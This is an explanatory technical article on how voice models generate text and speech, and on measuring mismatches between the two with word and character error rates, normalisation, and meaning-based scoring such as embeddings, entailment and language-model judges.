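# Measuring the mismatch between what a voice model says and the text it generates

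## How voice models produce text and speech, and why the two can differ

A voice model is an AI system that takes a person's speech as input and replies in speech. Developers usually start from a large language model, a network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most voice models still generate the text of each reply as a script for their speech, called the response text, while they produce the audio that the listener hears, called the spoken output. Anyone who scores or monitors a voice model through its response text alone assumes that the spoken output contains the same words.

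Language models handle discrete symbols, so audio must also be converted into discrete symbols. A tokeniser cuts sound into short frames and assigns each frame one or more codes, called speech tokens, and a decoder turns a sequence of codes back into a waveform. A common rate is 12.5 frames a second, and *FLM-Audio* (2025) reports that a second of speech corresponds to only three or four text tokens. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that generate both text and speech as learning a joint distribution, *p*(text, speech), and notes that they vary widely in how they arrange the two. Four arrangements are common.

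### One answer through four architectures

Suppose a user asks about a painkiller and the model's text reads: "You can take two tablets now, but not with alcohol."

A cascaded system uses three separate programs. An automatic speech recogniser turns the question into text, a language model writes the ten-word reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it out. The text-to-speech program works only from the finished text and the chosen voice, without access to the question or the language model's internal state. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks of this pipeline as delay, errors that compound across recognition and synthesis, and a limited capacity for emotional nuance. Because the text is produced separately, it is easy to identify, but the speech may not match it exactly. Many modern text-to-speech programs are themselves language models that generate speech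 tokens one after another, and *TADA* (2026) reports that the mismatch in length between the text and the longer speech sequence often triggers hallucinations, in which the speech departs from the text.

A thinker-talker model ties its speech more closely to its text. In the basic version, as *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes it, an audio encoder converts the question into tokens, and the thinker, a language model, uses them to generate a response in text tokens. The talker, a second network, maps each text token to a run of speech tokens, and a decoder turns sliding windows of that run into sound.

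Qwen2.5-Omni gives its talker more information, both the text tokens and the thinker's hidden representations, which are the vectors the thinker uses to pick each word. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains why the talker needs both. Speech starts before the text is complete, and the hidden representations carry the tone and attitude of the text still to come. But they group words by meaning rather than sound, so two words that sound nothing alike can have very similar vectors. "Two" and "three" might be such a pair in the tablet answer, and the text token determines which one the talker should pronounce. The design needs no word-by-word timing between text and speech, which simplifies the training data but means the talker has to learn how the two match.

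An interleaved model generates text and speech with one network, in one sequence. GLM-4-Voice alternates between blocks of 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, starting with text. Zeng and colleagues split the task into generating a text answer from the spoken question, then generating speech from the question and the text together. Because the blocks alternate, the user doesn't have to wait for the full text before hearing speech. In this example, the first text block would hold roughly the whole sentence, while the 26 speech tokens after it last about two seconds and might get as far as "tablets". The network then keeps generating speech tokens until it finishes the sentence, and each new token depends on the question, the text and the speech so far. The ratio of one text token to two speech tokens keeps the text ahead of the speech. Zeng and colleagues point out that if the speech overtook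 the text, the speech tokens would lack the context they need.

Moshi, an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai, runs text and speech as parallel streams. Every 80 milliseconds it takes in the user's audio, its own audio and its own text. A large network predicts the next text token, and a smaller one then predicts eight audio tokens for the same instant, as *RetroThinker* (2026) summarises. Most of the text stream is padding because words take longer to say than to write, as *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes. The token for "two" appears as the sound of "two" begins, and the audio at that moment depends on that token and on everything earlier. The later word "alcohol" is not yet in either stream. The same design works as a text-to-speech program if the text stream is shifted ahead, so that text determines the words, and as a speech recogniser if the audio is ahead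 and determines them instead.

Other parallel designs relax the timing. *FLM-Audio* writes each sentence as one unbroken run, at most a token or two ahead of the speech, and then fills the text channel with waiting tokens until the speech ends or new input interrupts it. *CharDuplex* (2026) matches text to speech only at the level of the whole turn, so no text token has to coincide with its spoken word. Still, giving the text some lead over the speech seems to be necessary. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) finds that a talker speaking from word-level text makes almost four times as many word errors with no lead as with a lead of four frames. Longer leads within the tested range brought no further gain.

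### Why no step forces the words to match

In all four designs the response text is an input to the speech. It narrows down what the speech is likely to be, and that is all it does. For an interleaved model the two draws are:

- text from *p*(text | question)
- speech from *p*(speech | question, text)

A cascaded system omits the question from the second line, and a parallel model samples both text and speech at every step. In either case, the speech is sampled from a distribution over sequences of speech tokens. Training moves most of the probability onto sequences that sound like the text, but other sequences keep a little, and sampling will sometimes pick one of them. None of these designs includes a component that checks the speech and has it regenerated if a word is wrong.

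Generating speech also leaves less room for error than generating text. A language model writing a reply can usually choose among several acceptable words. A speech generator has to match the pronunciation of the target text and the timbre, rhythm and emotion of the reference voice at once, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) argues that these requirements constrain almost every token. The tablet answer needs around 50 speech tokens. If each had, hypothetically, an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling a word, about 5% of such answers would contain an error.

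Training data also introduces errors. Qwen Team traces hallucinations in its talker to label noise and mispronunciations in the pre-training data, which are hard to avoid when the data covers many speakers and situations. The team collected good and bad readings of the same text, ranked them by word error rate (roughly, the share of words that a speech recogniser's transcript gets wrong against a reference) and by misplaced pauses, and trained the talker to prefer the good ones. This makes wrong words less likely, but nothing checks the words as the model speaks them.

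The decoder comes last, and it can make words unclear even when the speech tokens are correct. Zeng and colleagues report a word error rate of 8.43% when human recordings pass through GLM-4-Voice's tokeniser and decoder without the language model. This figure includes mistakes by the speech recogniser.

### The forms a mismatch can take

Each row below starts from the same response text, "You can take two tablets now, but not with alcohol."

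| Form | What reaches the listener |
|---|---|
| Substitution | "You can take ten tablets now, but not with alcohol." |
| Omission | "You can take two tablets now, but with alcohol." |
| Early stop | "You can take two tablets now." |
| Extra speech | "You can take two tablets now, two tablets now, but not with alcohol." |
| Unintelligible audio | Slurred syllables or noise in place of some or all of the words |
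| Speech with no text | A word or sound while the text stream is empty |
| Text with no speech | Silence |

Speech with no text does occur in practice. *An LLM Is All You Need* mentions an earlier talker that produced sound before the first word in 3.6% of its outputs. The newer talker never did this, but the two differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which change eliminated the problem.

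A voice model should stop speaking when the user interrupts, so an early stop is not necessarily a fault. When a user interrupts *CharDuplex*, the model emits an end marker and stops without finishing the remaining text or speech. But if it had already generated the text "but not with alcohol" and not yet spoken it, the log contains a warning that the user never heard, and someone reading the log cannot tell.

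### Four things to compare

Comparing the response text with the spoken output requires transcribing the speech first. A human listener can do this, but at scale researchers use an independent speech recogniser, whose output is called the recogniser transcript. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for spoken interaction in Chinese, uses this method. It notes that a model that generates both text and speech may put different content in each, so a score on the text alone is not enough to characterise the spoken reply. It then normalises the response text and the recogniser transcript in the same way and counts the errors between them. These errors can come from either the voice model or the recogniser.

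Commercial services return text, called a provider transcript, alongside their audio. If the service passes on the response text, the provider transcript shows what the model wrote and is no evidence of what the user heard. If the service runs a recogniser over the audio, the transcript is evidence of the sound but includes the recogniser's errors. A customer who doesn't know which method the service uses cannot treat the provider transcript as a record of the conversation.

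### Choosing the reference text

Comparing texts also requires deciding which text the speech should have matched. If a model writes private reasoning, that text should exclude it.

*STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds such reasoning to GLM-4-Voice. The model alternates blocks of up to 100 reasoning tokens with the usual 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, and only the speech tokens become sound. It generates the reasoning in spare time during playback. A block of speech lasts about two seconds, in which the hardware used in the paper generates around 160 tokens. The next text and speech blocks need 39 of those, leaving about 121 for reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the variant that reasons first wrote an average of 322 reasoning tokens and 74 text tokens per answer. Comparing the audio with all of that text would count about four fifths of the text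 as missing, even if the model had pronounced every intended word perfectly.

Mini-Omni-Reasoner would produce the same false alarm. Its thinker repeatedly writes two response tokens followed by eight silent reasoning tokens, and the talker voices only the response tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the model that Xie and colleagues started from, speaks its working aloud and averages 116 words per reply, compared with 43 for Mini-Omni-Reasoner. The reference should include whatever text the design sends to be voiced, regardless of what that text looks like, so it should include the working for Qwen2.5-Omni but not for Mini-Omni-Reasoner.

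The reference text can also be incomplete. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills the silence while a model reasons by speaking short remarks about its progress, written by a separate small language model. If the audio is compared with the final response alone, these remarks appear as whole sentences of extra speech. The reference should include the remarks that the system played, but not those it cancelled because the answer was ready.

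Even with the right kind of text, a block-by-block comparison can find errors that disappear once the blocks are joined. In one example from *STITCH*, this would happen because a 13-token block ends in the middle of "$50,000" and the next text block starts with the last three zeros.

The mismatch is harder to measure when a model's text runs ahead of its speech. MiniCPM-o 4.5, for example, can write long stretches of text that it may never speak. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) handles this by cutting the text at the word boundary where it best matches the speech recogniser's transcript, keeping the longer version in a tie. This avoids counting words the model had not yet reached as errors. However, if the model stops mid-sentence for no good reason, the cut also removes the unspoken ending from the reference text, so the score doesn't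 reflect the early stop.

### The claim of close alignment

Chiang and colleagues say that interleaved and thinker-talker models generate text first and speech second, and that "the text is highly aligned with the speech". They allow that the two may differ slightly in meaning in thinker-talker models. Their argument rests mostly on the models' design. The text guides the speech, and the ratio of text to speech tokens ensures that each word is generated as text before it is due to be spoken. This shows that the speech generator had access to the right words, but not that it spoke them.

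Chiang and colleagues' own paper gives some reason for caution about the claim that text and speech are "highly aligned". They chose an interleaved model partly because earlier work found that thinker-talker models need careful tuning before text and speech align well. Because they expected the two to agree, they scored their models on the text tokens. When they scored transcripts of the audio instead, results fell by around 3% to 6%. Some of that drop surely comes from speech recognition errors. But a wrong word that leaves the answer intact doesn't lower the score, so the drop is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mismatch rate. Testing the claim requires comparing the words directly.

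## Word error rate between the transcribed speech and the generated text

Researchers usually compare the spoken words with the generated text using word error rate (WER), a measure from speech recognition. WER normally grades a recogniser by comparing its output with a person's transcript of the same speech. To test a voice model, researchers transcribe its speech with a recogniser and calculate WER in the same way, but use the model's generated text in place of the human transcript.

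Gong (2026), in *MiniMind-O Technical Report*, applies the measure on a scale small enough to examine individual answers. MiniMind-O is an open thinker-talker model with about 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards. Gong compares the talker's speech with the thinker's text rather than with an outside script, so a wrong numeral or a mangled name counts as a mismatch inside the model.

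### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and save the response text.
2. Record the spoken output from the same run.
3. Transcribe the recording with an independent recogniser.
4. Normalise the response text and the recogniser transcript by the same rules.
5. Align the two texts word by word, using as few edits as possible.
6. Count the edits and divide by the number of words in the response text.

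The text and the audio have to come from the same run because a model that samples its tokens may word its answer differently the next time. *TELEVAL* has the models it tests pick the most probable token at every step, which makes the results reproducible. But a deployed model that samples may pick less probable speech tokens, so its mismatch rate could differ.

For the third step, Gong uses a recogniser called Qwen3-ASR-Flash. *TELEVAL* uses Paraformer-zh for Chinese and Whisper-large-v3 for English.

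Normalisation removes differences that nobody could hear. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of clinical speech recognition in India, lowercases both texts, strips punctuation and standardises numbers before computing WER. Chinese text may also need converting from traditional to simplified characters. A voice model's response text can contain symbols that a recogniser would never output, such as asterisks for bold type or a bullet at the start of a line, and these must also be removed.

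Normalisation rules can also hide real errors. Suppose the response text is "Take 1.5 tablets", the model says "take fifteen tablets", and the recogniser writes "take 15 tablets". A script that deletes all punctuation turns "1.5" into "15", and the two texts match perfectly. Converting numbers to words before removing punctuation would avoid this, but some numbers have more than one correct reading. For example, "1876" is read as "eighteen seventy-six" if it is a year and can be read as "one thousand eight hundred and seventy-six" if it is not. If the normaliser allows only one reading, the other will count as several errors.

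### Aligning the texts and counting errors

Once both texts are in the same form, a program finds the smallest number of edits that turns the response text into the transcript. Each edit replaces a word (a substitution, S), removes a word that is only in the response text (a deletion, D), or adds a word that is only in the transcript (an insertion, I). This number is the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance.

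The program builds the answer up from shorter pieces. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the fewest edits that turn the first *i* words of the response text into the first *j* words of the transcript. If one side is empty, every word on the other side costs one edit, so *d*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *d*(0, *j*) = *j*. Otherwise, *d*(*i*, *j*) is the smallest of:

- *d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes a word
- *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts a word
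- *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*, which pairs two words, where *c* is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't

The last value the program computes covers both texts in full and equals S + D + I. With *N* as the number of words in the response text, the rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / *N*

Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, give the same formula for grading recognisers.

A longer version of the painkiller answer has 20 words: "You can take two tablets now, but not with alcohol. Wait six hours before the next dose and drink water." The recogniser might return "you can take ten tablets now but with alcohol wait six hours before the next dose and drink some water". After normalisation, three differences remain.

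| Response text | Transcript | Error |
|---|---|---|
| two | ten | Substitution |
| not | – | Deletion |
| – | some | Insertion |

The WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 20, or 15%. Some studies instead report 1 − WER, which is 85% here, so that a higher score is better. *TELEVAL* calls this score speech-text consistency.

Each of the three errors adds five percentage points to the WER, although the one involving "some" is harmless and the other two are dangerous. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) lists this equal weighting among the limits of WER. Wahde and Virgolin give the loss of "not" as an example of a single error that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The usual remedy is to score differences in meaning.

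### Counting characters instead

Character error rate (CER) uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words. It is the natural choice for Chinese because Chinese has no spaces between words, and two programs that split a sentence differently would get different values of *N*, and possibly different errors, from the same pair of texts. This is why *TELEVAL* reports 1 − CER for Chinese and 1 − WER for English.

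In the tablet answer, changing "two" to "ten" takes two character edits, losing "not" takes three and adding "some" takes four. The response text has 82 letters, so the CER is 9/82, or about 11%. Under CER, the harmless insertion counts more than either of the other errors because "some" has the most letters. A wrong word that is spelled much like the right one adds little to CER, which is reasonable for a misspelt name but not for an instruction in which "now" has become "not".

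Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, nevertheless recommend CER for English as well. They compared several metrics with people's judgements of English transcripts and found that WER agreed with those judgements least. Because they studied how good a recogniser's transcript looks to a person, their evidence doesn't establish whether CER also tracks what matters to someone listening to a voice model.

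WER can be well above zero even when CER is 0. In Gong's results, two other models each gave a book recommendation with a CER of 0 and a WER of 18.2%. Gong does not print the transcripts, but a difference in spacing would explain both scores. If the response text has "Mockingbird" and the recogniser writes "Mocking Bird", the letters are identical, but the word alignment needs one substitution and one insertion. Two errors in an 11-word answer give a WER of 18.2%.

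### What each kind of error suggests

The breakdown into substitutions, deletions and insertions helps identify what went wrong in the speech. Deletions are words in the response text that are missing from the transcript. A single deletion in the middle of a sentence suggests a skipped word, while a run of deletions at the end suggests that the speech stopped early. Insertions suggest extra speech, and if the inserted words repeat the ones just before them, the model probably got stuck in a loop. Substitutions are harder to interpret because a mispronounced word and a mistranscribed one look the same.

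When audio is slurred or noisy, the recogniser may return nothing for that stretch, which the alignment counts as deletions, or it may output wrong words, which count as substitutions and insertions.

The *MiniMind-O* documentation reports that longer English speech is more prone to mispronunciation and missing words. Mispronunciations should appear as substitutions and missing words as deletions. A breakdown by error type would show how much each fault contributes, but the published tables give only overall CER and WER.

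Even a published breakdown needs careful reading, because the smallest number of edits can often be reached in more than one way. Suppose the text is "take two now" and the transcript is "take now please". One alignment substitutes "now" for "two" and "please" for "now". Another deletes "two", matches "now" with "now" and inserts "please". Both use two edits, so the WER is the same, but the breakdown shows two wrong words in the first case, and one skipped word and one added word in the second. *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) argues that edit-distance alignment often misses the pairing a person would find plausible, and proposes an algorithm that also compares the characters within words.

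The number of deletions minus the number of insertions doesn't depend on the alignment. It always equals the number of words in the response text minus the number in the transcript. If a 100-word text produces a 60-word transcript, any alignment has at least 40 deletions.

### Scores above 100% and scores that don't exist

WER can exceed 100%, because the transcript can contain any number of extra words while *N* counts only the words in the response text. If the text is "Yes" and the model says "Yes, you can take it", the four insertions are divided by one word, so the WER is 400% and the consistency score, 1 − WER, is −300%. WER can exceed 100% only when the transcript has more words than the response text, since the edit distance is never larger than the word count of the longer of the two.

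Such answers distort averages. If 99 answers are perfect and the hundredth is this one, the average WER is 4% and the average consistency is 96%. Only one answer in a hundred has any error, so the 4% is neither the share of words that are wrong nor the share of answers that are wrong. Capping each answer's WER at 100% would limit the distortion, but when the generated text is a single word, a reply that gets that word wrong would then score the same as one that repeats itself for a minute.

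WER is a poor measure of two of the most serious mismatches. When a model speaks while its text stream is empty, *N* is zero and the WER is undefined. When a model writes an answer but produces silence, every word is a deletion and the WER should be 100%. But some scoring scripts count missing audio or an empty transcript as a failed test item and exclude it from the average. The average can then improve when a model falls silent more often, and readers can't tell that this is the reason unless the study also reports the number of failed items.

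### How often they disagree depends on the unit

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the results from many answers. They can pool the words, dividing the total errors by the total words in the response texts, or compute a WER for each answer and take the average. Suppose a model gives two answers, a single word that it gets wrong and 99 words that it gets right. Pooling gives 1 error in 100 words, or 1%, while averaging 100% and 0% gives 50%.

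Both figures are correct. The pooled rate gives equal weight to every word the model was due to say, so long answers dominate it. The average gives equal weight to every answer, so a single error in a very short answer can dominate it. Gong averages over answers.

Neither figure is the share of answers that contain an error, which is probably what most people mean by how often the speech and text disagree. A voice model that gets 99% of its words right could still depart from its text in most of its long answers. If each word has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of *n* words has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of containing at least one error, which is about 10% for 10 words, 40% for 50 words and 87% for 200 words.

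Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A talker that loses its place may garble several words in a row, and a loop produces many insertions at once. If the rate stays at 1% and the length at 50 words, but errors come only in runs of five, there is on average one run for every ten answers instead of one error for every two, and only about 10% of answers contain an error. At the extremes, a WER of 1% could mean that half of the answers have one wrong word each, or that one answer in a hundred is entirely wrong. The WER alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a study of how often mismatches happen has to count affected answers directly.

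If every answer is a single word and the speech adds no extra words, the word error rate equals the share of answers that are garbled. vLLM's *Qwen3-Omni talker garbles one-word answers* (2026), a bug report from a project that builds software for running AI models, puts that share at about 13% to 27% of requests for one-word replies. This range doesn't apply to longer answers, which would need a new count.

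### One number that makes up most of an average

Gong compared three models in English by asking each the same 20 questions, with an instruction to reply in one short sentence. The average character error rate (CER) was 0.096 for minimind-3o, the standard version of MiniMind-O, compared with 0.010 for Mini-Omni and 0.037 for Mini-Omni2. The last two are earlier open models about five times the size of minimind-3o.

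One answer accounts for about 73% of minimind-3o's average CER of 0.096. When asked for the speed of light, the model scored 1.41, out of a total of 1.93 across all 20 answers. Fifteen answers scored zero. Without the speed-of-light answer, the average falls to about 0.027.

Gong attributes the score to the number 299,792,458, which is in digits in the response text but which the recogniser may spell out as "two hundred ninety nine million…". For example, a model might perfectly read the seven-word sentence "Light travels at 299,792,458 metres per second". Spelled out, the number takes 14 words. The alignment counts one of them as a substitution for the digits and the other 13 as insertions, so flawless speech gets 14 errors in seven words, a WER of 200%. In characters, nine digits become 77 letters. The WER would be zero if the normaliser had first written the number the same way in both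 texts.

The spelled-out number probably explains only part of the score. The same answer has a WER of 1.471 and, according to Gong's figures, is 16 to 30 words long. In that range, only 25 errors in 17 words gives that WER. The spelled-out number accounts for 14 of those errors. A second figure in the answer, such as 186,282 miles per second, would add nine more, but a burst of unwanted speech might do the same, and it's impossible to tell which it was without the transcript.

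A different question offers better evidence that number format affects these scores. When asked how many planets there are in the solar system, Mini-Omni scored a WER of 0.125 and a CER of 0.156. If its text was "There are 8 planets in the solar system" and the recogniser wrote "eight", there would be one error in eight words (0.125) and five character edits in 32 characters (0.156). The match with both scores is unlikely to be a coincidence. This answer accounts for over three quarters of Mini-Omni's average CER, even though the model very likely said it correctly.

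The table compares three ways of summarising the same 20 answers.

| Model | Average CER | Average CER without the speed-of-light question | Answers with any word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 0.010 | 0.011 | 3 of 20 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 5 of 20 |
| minimind-3o | 0.096 | 0.027 | 5 of 20 |

The average CER of minimind-3o is about 2.6 times that of Mini-Omni2. Leaving out one question lowers the ratio to about 1.4, and the two models have the same share of answers with any word error. That share is also uncertain because there are so few answers, so 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from roughly 11% to 47%.

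The models also generated their own answers, so they were not reading the same words aloud. Mini-Omni had a word error rate of zero on its answer about the speed of light. It may have pronounced the full number perfectly, with the recogniser transcribing it as digits, or it may have written the number in words or given a rounder figure. A model that avoids digits in its text has an advantage under this procedure that is unrelated to its speech.

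The same outlier undermines one of Gong's conclusions. Gong reports that minimind-3o keeps up with Mini-Omni2 on answers of up to 15 words but falls behind on those of 16 to 30 words, where the talker has to keep its pronunciation steady across a full clause. In that range, minimind-3o averages a CER of 0.133 over 11 answers, against 0.006 over six for Mini-Omni2. But the 11 include the speed-of-light answer, and the other ten average about 0.005. These figures give almost no evidence of a weakness at medium length, though the model may have one that 20 questions were too few to reveal.

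The second-largest outlier, minimind-3o's CER of 0.425 when asked who invented the telephone, is harder to dismiss. Gong attributes it to a small variation in a name dominating the score of a short answer. But two errors in a surname would not be enough, since more than four in every ten characters would have to differ. The recogniser may have formatted a date differently as well, or the talker may have said the wrong words. Here too, printing the two texts side by side and listening to the recording would show what happened.

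## Scoring whether the speech and the text mean the same

Suppose a voice model's response text is "Do not take more than two tablets a day" and its speech leaves out "not". The listener hears advice to take more than two, but only one of the nine words is missing, so the WER is 1/9, or about 11%. If the speech is instead "Two tablets a day is the most you should take", the advice is unchanged, but the alignment with the fewest edits substitutes all nine words and inserts a tenth. The WER of this harmless paraphrase is 10/9, or about 111%, which is ten times that of the dangerous omission.

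The same thing happens with real recordings. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a TED talk, a 12-word sentence that ends "you have not changed the story". One speech recogniser dropped "not" and had a WER of 8.33%. Another kept "not" but added "uh, well" at the start, and had a WER of 16.67%.

Four kinds of method are meant to score meaning instead: embedding similarity, entailment, judgement by a language model, and agreement on the final answer. Each needs a recogniser's transcript of the voice model's speech to compare with the response text, so if the recogniser mishears a "not", all four can give the wrong score.

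### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a language model assigns to a piece of text. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v** measures how similar the directions are:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Speech recognition researchers often use two measures based on it, SemDist and BERTScore. SemDist gives each text a single vector, for example the average of its token vectors, and converts the cosine similarity of the two vectors into a distance. BERTScore keeps one vector per token, matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities separately for each text's tokens.

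Both give a continuous score, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off below which two texts count as different. For the tablet instruction, there may be no cut-off that works. Suppose, for simplicity, that BERTScore gives identical words a similarity of 1 and every other word's best match 0.5. When the speech omits "not", the average similarity is 8.5/9 over the written words and 1 over the spoken words, and their harmonic mean is 0.97. The paraphrase shares only five words with the text and scores 0.76, so any cut-off that accepts it also accepts the reversed instruction. Real similarities depend on the surrounding words, so the exact figures would differ, but eight matching words will usually outweigh one missing word.

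Gu and colleagues tested BERTScore on 600 differences between recogniser transcripts and correct ones, half from Mandarin lessons and half from TED talks. Five people judged whether each difference changed the intended meaning, and the majority decided the label. BERTScore caught 91% of the meaning changes, but only 21% of the differences it flagged were meaning changes. Flagging every difference would have caught them all and been right about 30% of the time. BERTScore did this badly even though Gu and colleagues chose its cut-off using the same data, which should have favoured it.

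Embeddings do better when the task is to choose between two transcripts. Sharma and colleagues showed people a correct transcript and two recogniser transcripts, and asked which of the two was better at preserving the meaning and easier to read. The annotators were unanimous on only 48% of the comparisons, presumably the easier ones. On those, WER matched their choice 75% of the time and CER 86%. The best version of SemDist did slightly better than CER, but the gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24), and the best version of BERTScore did not beat CER. The embedding results also varied with the language model, the layer that supplied the vectors and how they were combined. So an embedding can help to show which of two transcripts is closer to the text, but that doesn't establish whether the closer one is close enough.

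### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. A natural language inference model takes two texts in order and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other, so a researcher tests for equivalence by running the model twice, swapping the texts for the second run.

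When the test fails, the direction of the failure helps identify the kind of mismatch. In each row below, the response text is "You can take two tablets now, but not with alcohol."

| Spoken output | Text entails speech | Speech entails text |
|---|---|---|
| "Two tablets are fine now, as long as you don't drink alcohol." | Yes | Yes |
| "You can take two tablets now." | Yes | No |
| "You can take two tablets now, but not with alcohol or coffee." | No | Yes |
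| "You can take two tablets now, but with alcohol." | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The case where the speech says "ten" instead of "two" shows why entailment should be tested in both directions. Permission to take ten tablets arguably includes permission to take two, so a model could reasonably classify the speech as entailing the text. A test in that direction alone would then miss a fivefold overdose. Testing whether the text entails the speech catches the error, because permission to take two tablets doesn't cover ten.

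Two-way entailment can also be too strict. If the speech adds "I hope you feel better soon", the text no longer entails everything in the speech, even though the mismatch isn't serious. Instructions are also hard to test. "Do not take more than two tablets a day" is neither true nor false, so it can't entail anything in the ordinary sense unless someone rewrites it as a statement, such as "The user should not take more than two tablets a day." When a 200-word answer is tested as a whole, a failure doesn't show which sentence caused it. Testing each sentence separately would help, but a sentence such as "Don't take it with alcohol" needs context to show what "it" refers to.

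Gu and colleagues left entailment out of their comparison, so it is unclear how it would have ranked on the same 600 differences.

### A language model as judge

A researcher can also give both texts to a general-purpose language model and ask whether they mean the same. The model can return a yes or no, a score or an explanation. It handles instructions, paraphrases and numbers in different formats, and a yes-or-no answer needs no tuned cut-off. But the result depends on the wording of the question and on which model answers it.

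Gu and colleagues compared a plain prompt with a structured rubric. With the rubric, the judge answers whether the two passages correspond and there is enough evidence to compare them, what changed in the meaning, and whether a reader could still recover the intended meaning from the surrounding sentences. Fixed rules then turn these answers into a label. The table gives their results. Its last column is the first percentage column divided by the second, expressed as the number of changes the method would report for every 100 real ones in this sample.

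| Method | Meaning changes caught | Flags that were correct | Flagged per 100 real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 91% | 21% | 425 |
| Plain prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 76% | 96 |
| Rubric without context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 82% | 100 |
| Rubric with context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 86% | 97 |
| Rubric with context, GPT-5.5 | 73% | 87% | 84 |
| Rubric with context, GPT-5.6-Luna | 89% | 71% | 125 |

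The plain prompt missed more than a quarter of the meaning changes, but its total was nearly right because false alarms offset most of the misses. A judge can therefore estimate the rate of mismatches well even when many of the answers it flags are not mismatches. The balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common meaning changes are. If they made up less than 30% of the sample, false alarms would be a larger share of the flags.

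Gu and colleagues conclude from the similar overall scores that the rubric is relatively insensitive to the choice of judge. That is fair for classifying individual differences, but the choice matters more for measuring how often speech and text disagree. On the same data, using GPT-5.5 would undercount changes by about 16%, and using GPT-5.6-Luna would overcount them by about 25%.

For a voice model, the context given to the judge should come from the spoken output, because a listener has only the speech. The rubric instead gives the judge ten correct sentences on either side of the one in question. If the model says the wrong dose twice, the correct text around each error could make both errors look recoverable, even though the listener never heard the right dose.

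Once a judge has labelled each difference, researchers can still count errors in words. Gu and colleagues' Semantic Impact Error Rate uses the WER formula but counts only the edits within differences that change the meaning. In the TED example, the transcript without "not" still scores 8.33%, while the one with "uh, well" drops to zero. Across seven recognisers, 31% to 66% of the errors fell within differences that changed the meaning. Because this share varies so much, researchers can't convert a WER into a rate of meaning errors by multiplying it by a fixed number.

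Other studies report that judges agree with people fairly well. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) asked 25 lay annotators and five experts whether each of 120 recogniser transcripts meant the same as the correct one. It reports that a language model's judgements tracked theirs in English, Chinese and mixed-language speech. *WAXAL* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro score transcripts from 0 to 1 for how well they preserved the meaning, and compared 99 of its scores with those of native speakers of Akan and Amharic. The correlation was 0.71, so the judge's scores account for about half the variation in the human scores. The average gap was 0.14, which is probably small enough for comparing systems but large for deciding about a single answer. *WAXAL*'s scoring scheme also penalises invented content more heavily than omissions,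 which may be wrong for cases like the tablet instruction, where the error is an omission.

### When the written and spoken answers differ by design

A judge is most useful when the two texts are worded differently on purpose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, built a model called Listen-Write-Speak that shows the user a written answer while it speaks a shorter one. The model works in one-second units, and in each unit of its reply it generates a few words to be spoken and then a few words of the written answer. A separate text-to-speech module voices the spoken words. The written answer can contain code, tables and other content that is hard to say aloud.

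The training data makes the two answers differ. Another language model, told not to add details, wrote each spoken reply as a friendly paraphrase about 30% to 40% as long as the written one. In one example, the model writes 73 words about *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and speaks 32. Even if every spoken word matched the text, the WER would be at least 41/73, or 56%, and it would not show whether the two descriptions conflict.

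Zhang and colleagues instead gave GPT-5 the user's question, the written answer and the words to be spoken, and asked whether the spoken answer was factually consistent with the written one. They used questions from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. GPT-5 found the two consistent in 589 of 636 cases, or 92.6%.

This is a weaker standard than semantic equivalence. If the written answer is "You can take two tablets now, but not with alcohol" and the spoken answer is "You can take two tablets now", nothing in the speech contradicts the text, so a judge could call them consistent. That is reasonable for a model whose speech is a summary, but it means the other 7.4% doesn't include every case where the listener missed something important.

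The 7.4% also depends on how accurate GPT-5 was as a judge, and Zhang and colleagues report neither its prompt nor a comparison with human judgements. Suppose it caught 73% of real contradictions, as the judge with the plain prompt did in Gu and colleagues' test. If it raised no false alarms, the 47 flagged answers would imply about 64 real contradictions, or 10%. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the consistent answers, the true number would be about 22, or 3.5%.

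GPT-5 compared two texts that the model generated, and neither was a transcript of the audio. One was the words to be spoken, which correspond to the response text in other voice models, and the other was a separate written answer. If the text-to-speech module said "ten" where the words to be spoken included "two", the consistency score would stay the same. The 92.6% therefore measures agreement between two written versions of an answer, not between either version and the audio.

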